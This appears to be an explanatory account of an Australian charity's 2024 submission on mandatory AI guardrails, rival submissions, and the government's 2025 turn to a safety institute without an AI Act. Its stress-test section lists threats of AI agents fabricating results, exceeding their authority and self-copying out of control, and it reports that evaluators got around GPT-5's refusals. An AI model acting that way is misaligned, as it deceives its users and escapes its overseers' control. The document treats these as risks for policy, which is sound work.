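# Good Ancestors Policy's 2024 submission on Australia's mandatory AI guardrails, and how the government responded

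## The 2024 guardrails proposal and the charity that answered it

Good Ancestors Policy is an Australian charity that lobbies for measures against global catastrophic risks, chiefly those from AI. In 2024, under its chief executive Greg Sadler, it made a submission to a federal consultation on mandatory rules for high-risk AI, backing the rules in principle but objecting to their design. Government policy changed considerably afterwards. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, described the government's public posture on AI as shifting from notably cautious to forward-leaning within two years. In November 2026 the government turned back towards regulation, with duties for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time.

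### The consultation

The government had consulted the public about AI once before, in 2023. That consultation, "Safe and responsible AI in Australia", drew over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In its interim response of January 2024, the government concluded that voluntary commitments would not prevent harm. Husic announced in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* that the government was considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings while leaving most low-risk AI alone.

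On 5 September 2024, Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a proposals paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The guardrails would be duties on those who build or use such AI, for example to test it before release. A temporary group of outside experts had advised on the options. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Husic (2024) said people wanted "protections in place if things go off the rails". The same day he released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard so that businesses could start similar practices before any law required them.

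Submissions closed on 4 October. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 300 (*Published responses*), including one from the Department of Home Affairs (*Home Affairs submission*). Four weeks is not long to answer sixteen questions, some of them about the shape of a whole Act. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of its submission, Good Ancestors complained that the window was less than half as long as in 2023. That is right if the 2023 window ended on 4 August, the closing date given in the Copyright Agency's *Submissions on Safe and Responsible AI available online* (2023). If it is measured to 26 July, the deadline the department had advertised earlier, the 2024 window was slightly more than half as long.

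### What would count as high-risk

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed that AI could be high-risk because of its use or because of its generality. For AI with known or foreseeable uses, each organisation would assess its own system against six principles. Five of them name harms:

- harm to a person's human rights
- harm to physical or mental health or safety
- adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
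- harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- harm to the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

Under the sixth principle, the organisation would weigh how severe and extensive those harms were by considering who would be harmed, how many people would be affected, how likely the harms were, and how well any safeguards worked.

In the department's examples, a program that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk because it can shut people out of work and discriminate between groups. Software that pre-fills payroll forms from attendance data probably would not be. Facial recognition could be high-risk if it decides who gets a government service, but not if it only unlocks a person's own phone.

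The EU and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, health care and policing. The department leaned towards principles because a list can catch harmless uses and because principles leave room for changes in the technology, but it asked submitters whether they would prefer a list. The drawback of principles is that a company has to judge its own product and hope that a regulator later agrees.

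The department treated general-purpose AI (GPAI) models separately and proposed to apply the guardrails to all of them. It defined a GPAI model as one that people can use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes", either directly or as a component of other systems. It took the wording, with small changes, from amendments to Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The definition depends on what the model can do, whatever its developer intended. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

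Elsewhere in the same paper, the department described the category as relating only to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but the definition has no capability threshold. It would cover a small model that a hobbyist can adapt to several tasks as well as GPT-4. EU law sets minimum duties for all GPAI models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The department left open a similar approach for Australia. It asked whether to single out high-risk GPAI models by computing power (with possible thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS, a count of arithmetic operations), by the advice of a scientific panel, or by some other indicator.

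### The ten guardrails and who would owe them

The guardrails would impose duties on developers and deployers. Developers design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications. Deployers supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One company can be both. End users would have no duties under the guardrails, though existing law would still apply to them.

The department wanted to assign each duty to whoever had the information and control to carry it out. A business that uses a model through a remote interface has little control over how the developer trained it, while one that downloads an open model can change it. The department left open for consultation how far a deployer could change a model before becoming a developer.

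The table groups the ten guardrails by purpose and keeps the department's numbering.

| Purpose | Guardrail | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 2. Risk management | Assess and reduce risks, including those inherent in a GPAI model | Follow the developer's instructions; manage risks of the particular use |
| | 3. Data governance and security | Check, trace and secure training and test data | Do the same for any data it adds |
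| | 4. Testing and monitoring | Test before release; keep refining the system afterwards | Watch the running system for new risks |
| | 5. Human oversight | Build in the means to understand the system and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| Informing people and partners | 6. Telling end users | Make AI-generated content possible to label | Tell people about AI decisions and interactions; label content |
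| | 7. Challenges and complaints | None listed | Set up an internal complaints process |
| | 8. Supply-chain transparency | Explain capabilities, limits and risks to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to developers |
| Proving compliance | 1. Accountability process | Publish roles, policies and a compliance strategy | Publish the same, including who oversees the system in use |
| | 9. Records | Document data, design, training and tests | Document deployment and use |
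| | 10. Conformity assessment | Complete one before deployment | Possibly repeat it after retraining or major change |

Under guardrail 2, on risk management, an organisation would identify risks using the high-risk principles, assess their effects, apply measures against them, and keep checking for new risks and whether the measures worked. The aim was to eliminate known or foreseeable risks or make them less likely, and to contain those that remained, with effort in proportion to their severity and likelihood. Some risks might be serious enough that the organisation should reconsider deploying the system at all. A GPAI developer would have to address every foreseeable use by its clients, while each client would be responsible only for its own use.

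Guardrail 4, the testing duty, would require organisations to measure a model against specific and objective metrics before release. The developer of a facial recognition system, for instance, would have to check its accuracy for different social groups. GPAI developers would also have to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous or unexpected capabilities. Organisations would keep monitoring a model after release because its performance can drift.

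Under guardrail 10, the conformity assessment, an organisation would use its records and accountability process to show that it had met the other guardrails before putting a high-risk system on the market. It would receive a certificate that it could show the public, and would repeat the assessment periodically. The department had not decided whether the assessor would be a third party, a government body or the developer itself. Much of the scheme's force depended on that choice, because a certificate that a company awards itself is much weaker than one from an outside examiner.

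Guardrail 9, on record-keeping, would also require developers training the largest and most advanced GPAI models, where dangerous abilities might emerge, to tell the Australian Government about the training runs. The department reasoned that computing power and underlying capability can be significant predictors of risk.

### Three legal routes

The proposed guardrails would not be binding without legislation. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out three ways to legislate but did not say which it preferred.

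Under Option 1, the domain-specific approach, agencies would review the laws they already administer, one at a time, and add the guardrails where they were missing. Existing regulators would enforce them with existing powers. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, which limits disruption, and a firm working in a single sector would face less duplication. Government could also learn as it went and deal with harms in their own context. However, the department expected Option 1 to worsen the gaps and inconsistencies in current law. Agencies might define the same system differently, and some regulators might lack the money, skill or inclination to act. Regulators could impose duties before a system's release only where a regime already allowed them, as the one for medicines and medical devices does. The department also thought this approach could be slow and would place a heavier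 burden on firms working across several sectors.

Option 2 was a framework Act. Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in one new law, but the provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would again handle enforcement, using the penalties already in each regime. The department thought this option would provide one source of definitions, reduce the burden on companies that answer to several regulators, fit better with other countries' rules, and leave fewer loopholes between laws. But it also listed drawbacks. Gaps would remain because the framework would apply only through the laws Parliament amended, and duties might never reach upstream developers. Getting many agencies to change their laws at about the same time would also be slow.

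Option 3, a standalone AI Act, would put definitions, duties and enforcement in one place. An independent AI regulator, either new or an existing body with wider powers, would enforce the guardrails where current regimes left gaps, and other regulators would keep their roles. The option was modelled on Canada's bill, with exemptions for sectors whose own laws already met the standard. The department said it would provide consistent definitions and enforcement, full coverage, and the power to impose duties on developers before release. It also said the Act would be more efficient than amending many laws, fit better with the EU and Canadian approaches, and build expertise in one regulator. The drawbacks were added complexity, possible duplication, harder coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to find or create the regulator.

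The paper leans towards Option 3, although the department did not say so. It noted that careful drafting could mitigate Option 3's duplication and coordination problems, whereas the reach of existing law limited Options 1 and 2. The difference was large for GPAI, because most of the highly capable models came from overseas developers and many existing Australian laws place obligations on the businesses that use AI rather than those that make it.

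### Good Ancestors

In a later appeal for funds, Good Ancestors said it put about 80% of its effort into AI safety and the rest into other catastrophic risks such as pandemics. It briefs officials and politicians directly, and encourages other groups and the media to press similar ideas from outside government. Sadler was a federal public servant for 15 years, with posts at Home Affairs and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The charity has received money from abroad. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended two grants totalling $582,000 over two years for its work on catastrophic risks.

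The charity entered this debate in 2023, worried that the government might be disregarding catastrophic risk in pursuit of economic benefit. *Safe and Responsible AI*, Good Ancestors' account of that year's submission, lists five requests. The charity asked the government to acknowledge potential catastrophic and existential risks from AI, to manage a wider range of risks, from misinformation and algorithmic bias to "rogue AIs", and to take a lead in international agreements. It also asked the government to build safety capability at home, with research funding, more expertise in government, and an Australian lab to assess and build safe models. The fifth request was to make sure the legal system holds people accountable for harms AI causes.

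Alongside the submission, Good Ancestors helped Australians for AI Safety, a group that addressed an open letter to Husic in July 2023, with Sadler as a spokesperson. The letter's requests overlapped heavily with the charity's own: recognise the catastrophic risks, address them alongside the known ones, work on international governance, and support safety research. The charity also ran workshops to help the public write submissions. About 50 people had attended by the time the post *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) announced the letter, and roughly 70% of them said they would otherwise have been unlikely to make a submission. Because attendees gave these answers to the organisers, they are only a loose guide to how many submissions the workshops added.

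By September 2024 the department had partly met the charity's first request. In its proposals paper, it wrote of potential catastrophic harm, "such as via weaponisation", and discussed loss of control over AI agents, though it said the likelihood and severity of that were unclear. Good Ancestors welcomed the paper as substantially more mature than the 2023 one.

On 30 September, four days before the deadline, the charity joined Effective Altruism Sydney for another workshop, a two-hour evening session in The Rocks. Effective Altruism Sydney is a local group in a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Luke Freeman posted a notice for the event promising a short talk by Sadler and draft materials for people's own submissions. The charity said it did not have time to coordinate the views of Australians for AI Safety as well. In its own submission, it supported binding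 duties for frontier developers and argued against applying a single set of guardrails to every model and company.

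## What Good Ancestors argued and where other submitters disagreed

In its summary of the submission, Good Ancestors singled out the risk-management guardrail, which it thought "could make a real difference when applied to leading AI labs". The charity devoted most of the submission to making the regulatory model more practical. It also urged Australia to write domestic rules that would influence behaviour abroad. In a detailed attachment, it compared the EU's AI Act with Canada's draft Act to find the best definitions of "high-risk AI" and "general purpose AI".

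The summary mentions neither Option 3, the standalone AI Act, nor an AI safety institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. Good Ancestors did ask for both in other papers. It requested an institute in a cyber security submission to an inquiry that began in October 2024, and again in a January 2025 pre-budget submission. It called for an AI Act in a 2025 white paper and in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on national cyber security strategy. None of these papers shows what it told the Department of Industry, Science and Resources in October 2024.

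### One set of guardrails for everyone

The charity's objection to a single set of guardrails was that it would probably lead to overregulation, underregulation or both. Its summary gives only this conclusion. The reasoning can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Organisations that make or use AI differ greatly in how much harm their systems could do, and in how much they can find out or change about those systems.
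2. A duty with the same content for all of them has to be pitched at some level of difficulty.
3. At a level that suits a frontier developer, small firms must do work that is beyond them or that prevents little harm.
4. At a level that suits a small firm, a frontier developer can comply without dealing with its most serious risks.
5. At a level in between, the duty may be too heavy for the small firm and still too light for the frontier developer.

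Suppose, for example, that a frontier laboratory sells access to a chatbot, a small medical clinic uses it to answer patients' questions, and the law requires both to test the model for dangerous capabilities before putting it into service. The laboratory has the model, the specialists and the training records, while the clinic has only a login. The clinic could try some alarming questions or hire a consultant, but it would probably learn nothing that the laboratory didn't already know. If Parliament softened the duty so that each organisation only had to check a sample of answers for accuracy, the clinic could do that in an afternoon, and its patients would benefit. But the laboratory could pass the same check with a model that also gives competent instructions for making a pathogen.

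The clinic example is a stronger argument against a uniform duty than against what the department proposed. Good Ancestors described the guardrails as applying across all AI models and systems. Read literally, that overstates their reach, because they would cover only high-risk uses and GPAI models. The department had also split the testing duty, so the clinic's share was only to monitor the system in use, and had asked for effort in proportion to risk.

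Some of the objection still holds, because the split relies on telling developers from deployers. The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, thought the department had defined the two badly. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) warned that a deployer whose outputs help to train a model might count as a developer too. The clinic could therefore count as a developer if the laboratory used its chats for training. The charity's argument is stronger still when applied to developers alone. A hobbyist who adapts a small general-purpose model would have to do adversarial testing, as a frontier laboratory would, with only the general promise of proportionality to distinguish their duties.

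The AIIA wanted separate obligations for model developers, application developers and deployers. It was mainly concerned about compliance costs, whereas Good Ancestors also worried that the rules would do too little about frontier models. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, had made a similar complaint about the government's 2023 discussion paper. It said the approach failed to target controls at the risks of particular applications and did not address the new dangers of frontier models.

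### Who should bear the risk

The charity was more explicit about responsibility in its submission to a consultation that the Australian Treasury opened in October 2024 on whether consumer law was adequate for AI. Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* argued that developers should "internalise" the risks of their systems, meaning that they should bear the cost of harm themselves. Otherwise the cost falls on Australian businesses, which feel commercial pressure to adopt AI even when they cannot assess it. The charity also thought that regulators had to catch most risky behaviour and impose consequences large enough to discourage it. A developer that expects regulators to miss most violations can treat an occasional fine as a business expense.

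Good Ancestors asked Treasury to plan for AI systems expected in the next few years as well as those already on sale, because an AI accident could do far more damage than a typical faulty product. It proposed two industry practices as starting points for the law. One is the model card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. The other is the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In 2025 Good Ancestors added that developers should not use their terms of service to pass risks to deployers who have no practical way to manage them.

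There is a reasonable case for leaving some of the burden on deployers. A developer cannot supervise every use of its model, and a clinic that lets a general chatbot assess chest pain has created a risk of its own. The University of Sydney's *Response to proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* favoured making deployers of high-risk systems equally responsible for compliance, so that they would use their buying power to demand safer products. That could work for a bank or a university, but a small clinic, the kind of customer Good Ancestors had in mind, has very little buying power.

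The Australian Treasury (2025) found that Australian consumers of AI products had protections similar to, and in some cases better than, those in the EU, the UK and Singapore. It saw no need for AI-specific changes to the consumer regulator's powers, but accepted that manufacturers' legal defences might need technical amendment where the manufacturer keeps some control over a product after supply, as the developers of many AI products do.

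### The case for a safety institute

In *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, the charity Good Ancestors told a parliamentary committee that unsophisticated attackers might, within the next term of government, be able to deploy thousands of AI agents that find and exploit software weaknesses. It wanted an Australian institute to evaluate models and tell policymakers what capabilities were coming. It also asked for a national risk assessment that considered future AI, and for the new law's explanatory memorandum to mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires.

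As part of its evidence, the charity cited a study in which GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are disclosed flaws that many users have not yet fixed. The figure was a good reason to worry about slow patching, but it was little evidence of whether a model could discover new flaws, which was the larger part of the charity's forecast.

Three months later, Good Ancestors made an economic argument for an institute in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, which asked Treasury for $8–50 million a year to fund one. The submission cited estimates that AI adoption could be worth $45–600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, and a Tech Council of Australia analysis that found a 156% difference in annual value between fast and slow adoption. It also reported that 69% of Australians were apprehensive about AI safety, the highest level in the world, and that lack of trust was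 the main barrier to adoption. The charity argued that an institute would reassure people, so they would adopt AI sooner and the economy would benefit. It added that Australia could win part of a global market in AI assurance technology (tools and services for checking AI systems), which it expected to reach $276 billion by 2030.

Good Ancestors put the institute's cost at 0.001–0.1% of the potential yearly benefit of AI adoption. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison overstates the case for the institute, because most of that benefit would arrive without it. The charity did not estimate how much extra adoption the institute would cause. A technical body few people have heard of might not change many minds about AI, but it would not need to change many to be worthwhile. Even using the charity's highest cost and lowest benefit, the institute would pay for itself if it raised the value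 of adoption by about 0.1%.

Good Ancestors also argued for an institute on grounds other than trust. It said that the government needed its own technical staff to oversee AI, and that Australia had already committed to creating or expanding such institutes by signing the Seoul Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from May 2024.

### A standalone Act or existing laws

CHOICE, a consumer group, made the fullest case for Option 3. CHOICE argued in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) that reform sector by sector would protect people in some markets before others and could leave new kinds of business uncovered. It wanted an AI Commissioner with powers to make rules and seek civil and criminal penalties. It also wanted a digital ombudsman, because a person harmed by an AI system may not know whether the problem is one of privacy, consumer rights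 or human rights.

In CHOICE's early 2024 survey of 1,058 households, 77% thought the government should require businesses to assess the risks of AI products before releasing them, and 69% thought an independent third party should do the assessing. These results strongly support mandatory guardrails, but they don't help in choosing between the three options because none of the questions CHOICE reported was about the legal route.

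Other supporters of an Act also wanted consistency. In its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network saw an Act as a default baseline to which the government could add rules for particular sectors. The University of Sydney had found that many businesses, even large ones, were confused about what they were allowed to do with AI, and it thought a dedicated Act would give them clarity. Science & Technology Australia, in *Mandatory guardrails for high risk AI* (2024), and the Australian Human Rights Commission, in *Guardrails for High-risk AI* (2024), also argued for an Act.

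The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission on the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) also favoured Option 3, an economy-wide Act. The Academy acknowledged that this would take longer than the alternatives, and called the delay a substantial risk because the value of the guardrails depended on how soon they were introduced.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, took the opposite view. Its *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) proposed that the government first ask whether existing law deals with a risk, then whether it could clarify or amend that law, and write new law only if the benefits would exceed the costs. The Commission concluded that this approach ruled out Option 3. It argued that courts would have to interpret a new Act, that a ruling in a competition case might not carry over to health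 care, and that businesses would be less certain about a new statute than about rules courts had already tested. The department had worried that existing regulators might lack the money or skill to act, but the Commission replied that governments could fix both.

The Commission also objected to judging AI against a standard of zero risk. It would instead compare a self-driving car with a competent human driver, and a diagnostic tool in a remote town with the care people there would otherwise get.

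Two regulators preferred Option 2, the framework law. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), eSafety, the online safety regulator, gave the most concrete example of duplication. In June 2024 it had registered a standard that would require certain generative AI services to review and test their models regularly, so that people could not use them to produce child abuse or pro-terror material. A new AI regulator might impose a second testing duty on the same services. eSafety also wondered whether every new technology would then need its own Act.

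The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, was also wary of a new regulator. In *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, the OAIC noted that the data governance guardrail overlaps with privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure law. It doubted that one new body could work well across all three, and expected the public to be confused about where to complain. It was willing to consider an AI regulator later, once the gaps in existing law were clearer.

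Both regulators had an interest in protecting their own remits, and the OAIC described itself as "in many ways the default regulator of AI", but their examples of overlap are real. Those examples concern harmful content and personal data. Neither regulator described a power to make a developer find out whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the case for a new law is strongest for that kind of requirement. The Productivity Commission's own tests would allow such a law if existing law could not be extended that far and the benefits were large enough, so the Commission's disagreement with Good Ancestors is largely about how serious and how near the risks from frontier models are.

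### Whether every general-purpose model is high-risk

CHOICE considered the department's plan to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models a minimum, and suggested that the government also ban some uses outright. Swinburne University of Technology also supported the plan in its *Input to the Department of Industry Science and Resources proposals paper* (2024), arguing that the models' broad capabilities and potential for harm justified classifying them as high-risk.

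The AIIA disagreed, saying the rule would catch low-risk uses such as customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical applications. It wanted the government to judge GPAI by its uses, with a short list of restricted uses. It also objected to a threshold based on computing power, such as the EU's, arguing that computing power is not the same as risk and that any fixed number would soon be out of date.

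The University of Sydney supported a standalone Act but opposed this part of the plan. It runs several chatbots on general-purpose models, including one that answers questions about university policies and procedures. It said that releasing that chatbot to students without further work could be high-risk, but giving it to policy staff who understand its limits would not be. It also asked whether the department meant to cover only the models or every system built on them.

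Much of the dispute depends on whether the definition covers only GPAI models or also every system built on them. If it covers only the models, the developer of the underlying model owes the duties, and the university's chatbot is high-risk only if it is put to a high-risk use. If it also covers the systems, the guardrails apply to a large share of ordinary office software. The Reserve Bank of Australia also sought clarity about the definition in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*.

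The Productivity Commission had a more basic objection, that rules based on hypothetical harms would be either ineffective or too restrictive. It preferred to "wait and see" how the technology developed and deal with real risks as they emerged. That is sensible when the harm is small or reversible, and the Commission noted that ordinary negligence and consumer law may be adequate for harms that people can undo or compensate. But Good Ancestors was mainly worried about harms for which waiting is a poor approach, such as a pandemic that a model helped someone to start, so it asked Treasury to regulate with future systems in mind.

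A narrower rule could meet many of these objections by placing heavy duties on the developers of the most capable models and regulating other models according to their use. That fits the charity's support for duties on frontier developers and its dislike of a single set of guardrails, although its summary does not record which definition of GPAI it recommended. Someone would still have to decide which models are the most capable. The University of Sydney suggested that expert panels keep reviewing the indicators and look beyond computing power to a model's reach, the setting where people use it and its potential for unexpected behaviour.

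### Influence over foreign developers

Good Ancestors told the department that Australia "needs to be courageous" and make sure its domestic rules shape global behaviour. In the consumer-law review, it argued that Australian law should do this by giving safety incentives to those best able to reduce the risks, which would help establish an international norm. The charity also thought time was short, and Sadler wrote in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* that Australia's chance to influence powerful AI systems was "rapidly closing".

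The Productivity Commission argued that Australia would do best as an international "regulation-taker", because it imports most of this technology and its exporters sell into much larger markets. Rules unique to Australia would add costs, especially for small firms, so the Commission wanted Australia to adopt recognised international standards and help write them in bodies such as the OECD. The AIIA feared that an overly complex framework would deter AI companies from entering the Australian market. The University of Sydney agreed that Australian rules had to work with those of other countries, but warned that dependence could also give large American companies undue influence over the regulator, which they might use to secure weaker guardrails.

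Following other countries has been more complicated than it sounded in 2024. According to CIPPIC's *Planned Obsolescence*, Canada's government introduced its draft Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. The draft Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The EU Act is in force and now has a code of practice for general-purpose models, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

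Some evidence suggests that Australia can hold foreign technology companies accountable. By October 2024 eSafety had issued 27 notices requiring online services to report on how they dealt with unlawful and harmful material, and had ordered eight providers to report every six months for two years. Foreign companies dominate social media, messaging and gaming, the services these powers cover. The notices show that an Australian regulator can demand information, but the submission offers little evidence on whether they changed how any company designs its products.

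Disclosure is probably also what Australia has the best chance of getting from AI developers, because many of them already do some of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that had published policies for managing the risks of their most advanced models. An Australian duty to publish such a policy would create little extra work for these companies. An unusual testing regime would create more, and would give them more reason to delay a product or keep it out of the country.

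Good Ancestors later suggested a more specific source of pressure. Its *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) proposed that operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and water companies, expect more disclosure from AI vendors than the industry currently provides. The charity argued that a vendor would almost certainly be an unacceptable risk if it would not give the safety institute and other outside evaluators a detailed account of its model. This plan is more modest than shaping global behaviour, and more believable, because a customer can refuse to buy. The charity did not estimate how much these customers' business is worth to a frontier developer.

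## The government's response to the end of 2025: a safety institute but no AI Act

For some months after submissions closed, the government seemed to be heading towards a law. In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence recommended a dedicated Act for the whole economy, similar to Option 3, with general-purpose models expressly included among high-risk uses. In January 2025 Husic said the government was in the final stages of developing its mandatory rules, as the presenter reminded his successor in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*. Husic had not introduced a bill when he lost his ministry in a factional reshuffle after Labor won the May election. The government settled the question in December, when it published a National AI Plan that relied on existing law.

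### A new minister

Senator Tim Ayres succeeded Husic as industry minister, with Andrew Charlton as assistant minister for technology. On 14 May, his first day, Ayres received an open letter from hundreds of AI experts, public figures and other citizens asking for a safety institute and an AI Act. Australians for AI Safety, which organised the letter, complained in *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) that Husic had been slow on both. It said every other country that had promised an institute at the 2024 Seoul summit had delivered one.

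Good Ancestors gave more detail in its *Australian AI Policy White Paper*. The Act it proposed would define high-risk systems through flexible regulations and focus on transparency and accountability. The charity also wanted the government to add specific guidance for advanced systems to the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which dealt in general principles. It considered these measures urgent because participants in forecasting markets expected models with human-like cognitive abilities before the next election. For the years after 2025, it suggested an international treaty that could cap AI capabilities.

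In *Interview with Sally Sara, Radio National Breakfast*, Ayres was asked what an AI Act should do and replied that his starting point was the opportunity for economic growth. He accepted that some laws might have to change, but he gave equal emphasis to making existing regulators more capable and would not guarantee an Act within the term.

### The Productivity Commission and the split in Labor

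On 5 August the Productivity Commission published *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the interim report of an inquiry the government had requested. It advised the government to look for gaps in current regulation that AI had exposed, fill them by amending that regulation where possible, and treat AI-specific rules as a last resort. The Commission also recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until this gap analysis was done, as the law firm Allens explained in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). The Commission had already opposed Option 3 in its 2024 submission, but its advice now carried more weight because the government was looking for ways to raise productivity.

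The Commission estimated that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to economic activity over ten years, and warned that economy-wide AI rules could make Australia "fall behind the curve". Because the estimate covers the total gain from AI, it is of little use for working out how much of that gain the guardrails would have prevented. It is also very uncertain. In its final report, the Productivity Commission (2025) cited early estimates of AI's effect on multifactor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) that ranged from 0.5% to 13% over a decade, and judged a gain above 2.3% likely.

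Within a week the disagreement inside Labor was public. Four government sources, including two ministers, told the journalist Paul Sakkal that the government was moving away from new AI laws. Sakkal (2025) reported in *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* that Ayres was working on a lighter model that would mostly use existing rules in areas such as privacy and copyright. Husic, by then on the backbench, said it took "exceptionally confident logic" to deny that a technology likely to reach every part of the economy needed an economy-wide approach. He argued that without a framework the government would be playing "Whac-A-Mole" and would have to correct course later.

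AI's reach is a weak argument for a single Act, because every sector it reaches already has laws and often a regulator that understands the sector. Husic's point about timing was better, because changing course later can't undo irreversible harms.

His opponents included Michelle Ananda-Rajah, a Labor senator who had researched the use of AI in diagnosing disease. She said an Act would stifle a local AI industry before it existed. Other opponents told Sakkal that Australian law could do little about the harms because no major AI company was in Australia's jurisdiction. They also said that specific abuses, such as sexual deepfakes, called for specific criminal laws. The unions wanted legislation too, but to bar AI from businesses that could not reach agreement with their workers about using it.

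### The charity's stress test

Good Ancestors tried to supply the missing gap analysis. On 19 August, while the Treasurer's economic roundtable was meeting, it released the AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey of 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. The survey borrowed its method from the UK's national risk assessment. Respondents judged how likely each of five threats was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe the harm would be, and whether current government measures were adequate. The threats were:

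- AI agents that do a task badly or fabricate the results
- AI agents that competently pursue a goal the user did not intend, or exceed their authority
- misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards
- access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon
- loss of control over a system that, for example, copies or improves itself

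For each threat, between 78% and 93% of respondents thought current measures were inadequate, according to The Strategist's article on the findings, *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The share was highest for loss of control. Respondents thought unreliable agents and the misuse of open-weight models were the threats most likely to cause harm. They put the likelihood of harm at 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities and 10–20% for loss of control.

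The median respondent expected loss of control to be "catastrophic", which Good Ancestors defined as more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or over $20 billion in economic cost. The median rating for access to dangerous capabilities was one level lower, "severe" (201–1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion), although 42% of respondents thought it would be catastrophic. Respondents still made access to dangerous capabilities their first priority for policy, presumably because they thought it much more likely than loss of control.

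A 40–50% chance of at least moderate harm is quite different from a 40–50% chance of hundreds of deaths. The threshold for moderate harm was more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than $20 million in cost, and one serious data breach could cost that much. The percentages are also opinions about events with almost no track record, collected by a charity that had been asking for an AI Act since at least May. The Strategist compared loss of control with pandemics, in both likelihood and consequence, by setting those opinions beside a British assessment that had far more history to draw on.

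The survey was more useful for working out who is responsible for what. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Sadler said nobody disputed that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator should handle AI in aircraft. But no regulator was in charge of the risks of general-purpose models. Many of those risks arise inside the developer's "black box", and he compared making Australian businesses manage them to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

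This conclusion does not depend on the exact probabilities. A full gap analysis would have to show, law by law, that no existing power could be stretched to cover these risks, and the charity did not do this. But anyone who thinks existing law is enough should be able to name the regulator responsible, and that is hard to do.

Good Ancestors concluded that both Labor camps were partly right. It said the government should strengthen existing regulation where it could, and pass an AI Act requiring developers to assess their models and add adequate safeguards before release. The charity pointed to GPT-5, which OpenAI had just launched. OpenAI had said the model might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats and had voluntarily added safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute found several ways around the model's refusals. An Act alone would not have fixed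 those weaknesses. Someone in government would still have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, which is one reason the charity also wanted a safety institute.

### From ten voluntary guardrails to six practices

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard had also contained ten guardrails, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources set out in *The 10 guardrails*. Nine closely matched the proposed mandatory ones. The tenth was for organisations to engage with the people their AI affected, whereas the mandatory version would have required a conformity assessment.

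On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, the government's lead body for helping businesses use AI, replaced the standard with simpler guidance built on six practices. The practices cover accountability, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring, and human control. The centre added templates that companies can adapt into their own AI policies, and the department wanted even the smallest organisations to be able to use the material.

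Simpler guidance was a sensible response to half of Good Ancestors' 2024 complaint, that one set of rules would be too demanding for small firms. It did not address the other half, the charity's request for a stronger standard with specific advice on advanced systems. A frontier developer would already be doing most of what the six general practices recommend.

### The AI Safety Institute

The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025 and committed $29.9 million to it a week later. It was to open in early 2026 inside Ayres's department. Ayres said at the announcement (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*) that it would test and monitor AI models, advise on gaps in regulation and in the government's capability, and work with the research community and the international network of similar institutes. Charlton presented the institute as fulfilling the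 Seoul commitment.

Good Ancestors had asked Treasury for $8–50 million a year for such a body. The ministers did not say how many years the $29.9 million would cover, but over four years it would come to about $7.5 million a year, just below that range.

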